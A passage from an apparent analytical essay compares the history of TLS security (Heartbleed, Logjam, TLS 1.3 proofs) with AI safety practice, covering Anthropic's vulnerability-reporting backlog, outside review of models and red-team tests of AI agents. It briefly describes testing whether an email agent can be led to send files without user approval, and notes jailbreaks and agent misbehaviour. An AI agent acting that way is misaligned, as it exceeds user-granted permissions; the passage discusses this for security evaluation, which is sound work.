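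Public warnings can also go unheeded. In 1996 Wagner and Schneier described how an attacker might exploit the interaction between different encryption options in SSL. Logjam, an attack published in 2015, relied on a similar weakness. Van der Merwe concludes that the developers of TLS had either forgotten or ignored the warning.

Patching a server was not always enough, because attackers might already have copied its secret key through Heartbleed. Operators also needed a new key and a new certificate, the file that proves a website's identity. Among popular sites that were still vulnerable two days after the disclosure, only 10% replaced their certificates within a month. Of those, 14% kept the old key, so the new certificate did not protect them against anyone who had copied it.

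Anthropic's search for flaws in open-source software shows the same gap between finding and fixing on a much larger scale. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, or 12%. Its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Because human review is the slowest step, outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of these. They confirmed 94% of those they reviewed.

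The share of flaws with patches is hard to interpret. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside review, and some of them may be false alarms. Many reports were also recent. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 reports, and the 629 patches would cover at most about 17% of those. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that the total number of reported flaws fell between October and November because many findings were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn others.

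These problems affect the exact figures, but they don't explain such a large backlog. Also, "patched" means only that the project has released a fix. Users still have to install it, and the slow final stage of the Heartbleed clean-up suggests that some won't for a long time.

Anthropic's figures show that access to code can produce reports much faster than people can deal with them. A developer that gave many more researchers deep access to its models could face a similar backlog unless it hired people to handle the results. Anthropic's dashboard covers only open-source projects, so the figures don't show whether maintainers of closed software would do better.

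The published flaws include several in software that implements TLS. One in the library wolfSSL, listed as critical, let attackers forge certificates for any website. The proofs about TLS 1.3 concern the protocol, so they don't rule out mistakes like this in software that implements it. Taking them as proof that every TLS connection is secure would be the abstraction error that Brundage and colleagues warn about in AI audits.

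### Practices that carry over to AI models

Early outside criticism is worth copying. A developer can't open a new model to everyone before release without, in effect, releasing it, but it can publish the rules it wants the model to follow, its planned tests and the results that would stop a launch. Researchers could then point out an overlooked danger or a badly designed test in time to correct it. Invited evaluators would still have to test the unreleased model itself. Academic journals and conferences can help by accepting careful studies that find no serious flaw, as they did for TLS 1.3, so researchers don't need a dramatic attack to get published.

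Regular measurement also partly carries over to AI models. Chauvin and colleagues' hourly checks of 189 model endpoints resemble internet scans because they use small, harmless requests to detect changes. But researchers know of no equivalent of the empty heartbeat for most dangerous behaviour, so they generally have to ask for the harmful answer itself, which may break the provider's terms.

The warning experiment could be repeated with companies that run the same open-weight model. If a researcher found a flaw and the developer released better weights, the researcher could warn a random half of the companies a few days before the rest to test whether direct warnings led them to replace the old model sooner. The companies would be difficult to find, though. Durumeric and colleagues looked up contact details in public records of internet addresses, but no comparable public register lists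 who runs which model. The researcher would also need a good reason to delay any warning about a flaw that attackers were already using.

Researchers can apply software security methods to AI agents most directly by testing the limits around the model. Rescorla says current best practice is to assume that the model will misbehave and to restrict the damage it can do. For example, a company might state that its email agent can't send a file to a new address without the user's approval. This is a clear security claim because a tester can disprove it by getting the agent to do this, regardless of what the model writes. Such claims can still be hard to check. Rescorla warns that some tools let an agent run any command on the user's computer, which makes the safety of those tools very hard to judge.

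Researchers can't mathematically prove how a general-purpose model will behave, the way they can prove properties of a protocol. Cremers and colleagues could consider every sequence of messages allowed by their model of TLS, with any number of connections, but someone testing a chat assistant can try only a sample of possible prompts. There is also no standards body that can change every company's AI model, so a jailbreak that affects several models may need a separate fix for each.

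People who find the comparison with software misleading are right about these differences. They can also fairly object that the comparison encourages developers to treat each harmful answer as a bug and to expect the model to be safe once they have fixed enough bugs. Models are harder to repair than most programs, and Rescorla writes that nobody yet knows how to eliminate the risk of misbehaviour entirely.

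The history of TLS gives that objection some support. Years of separate patches failed to stop variations of Bleichenbacher's attack, until TLS 1.3 dropped RSA key exchange, the method of sending secrets that had made the attack possible. AI developers can't remove a dangerous ability from a model's weights as cleanly, but they can take away a tool or permission that an agent doesn't need.
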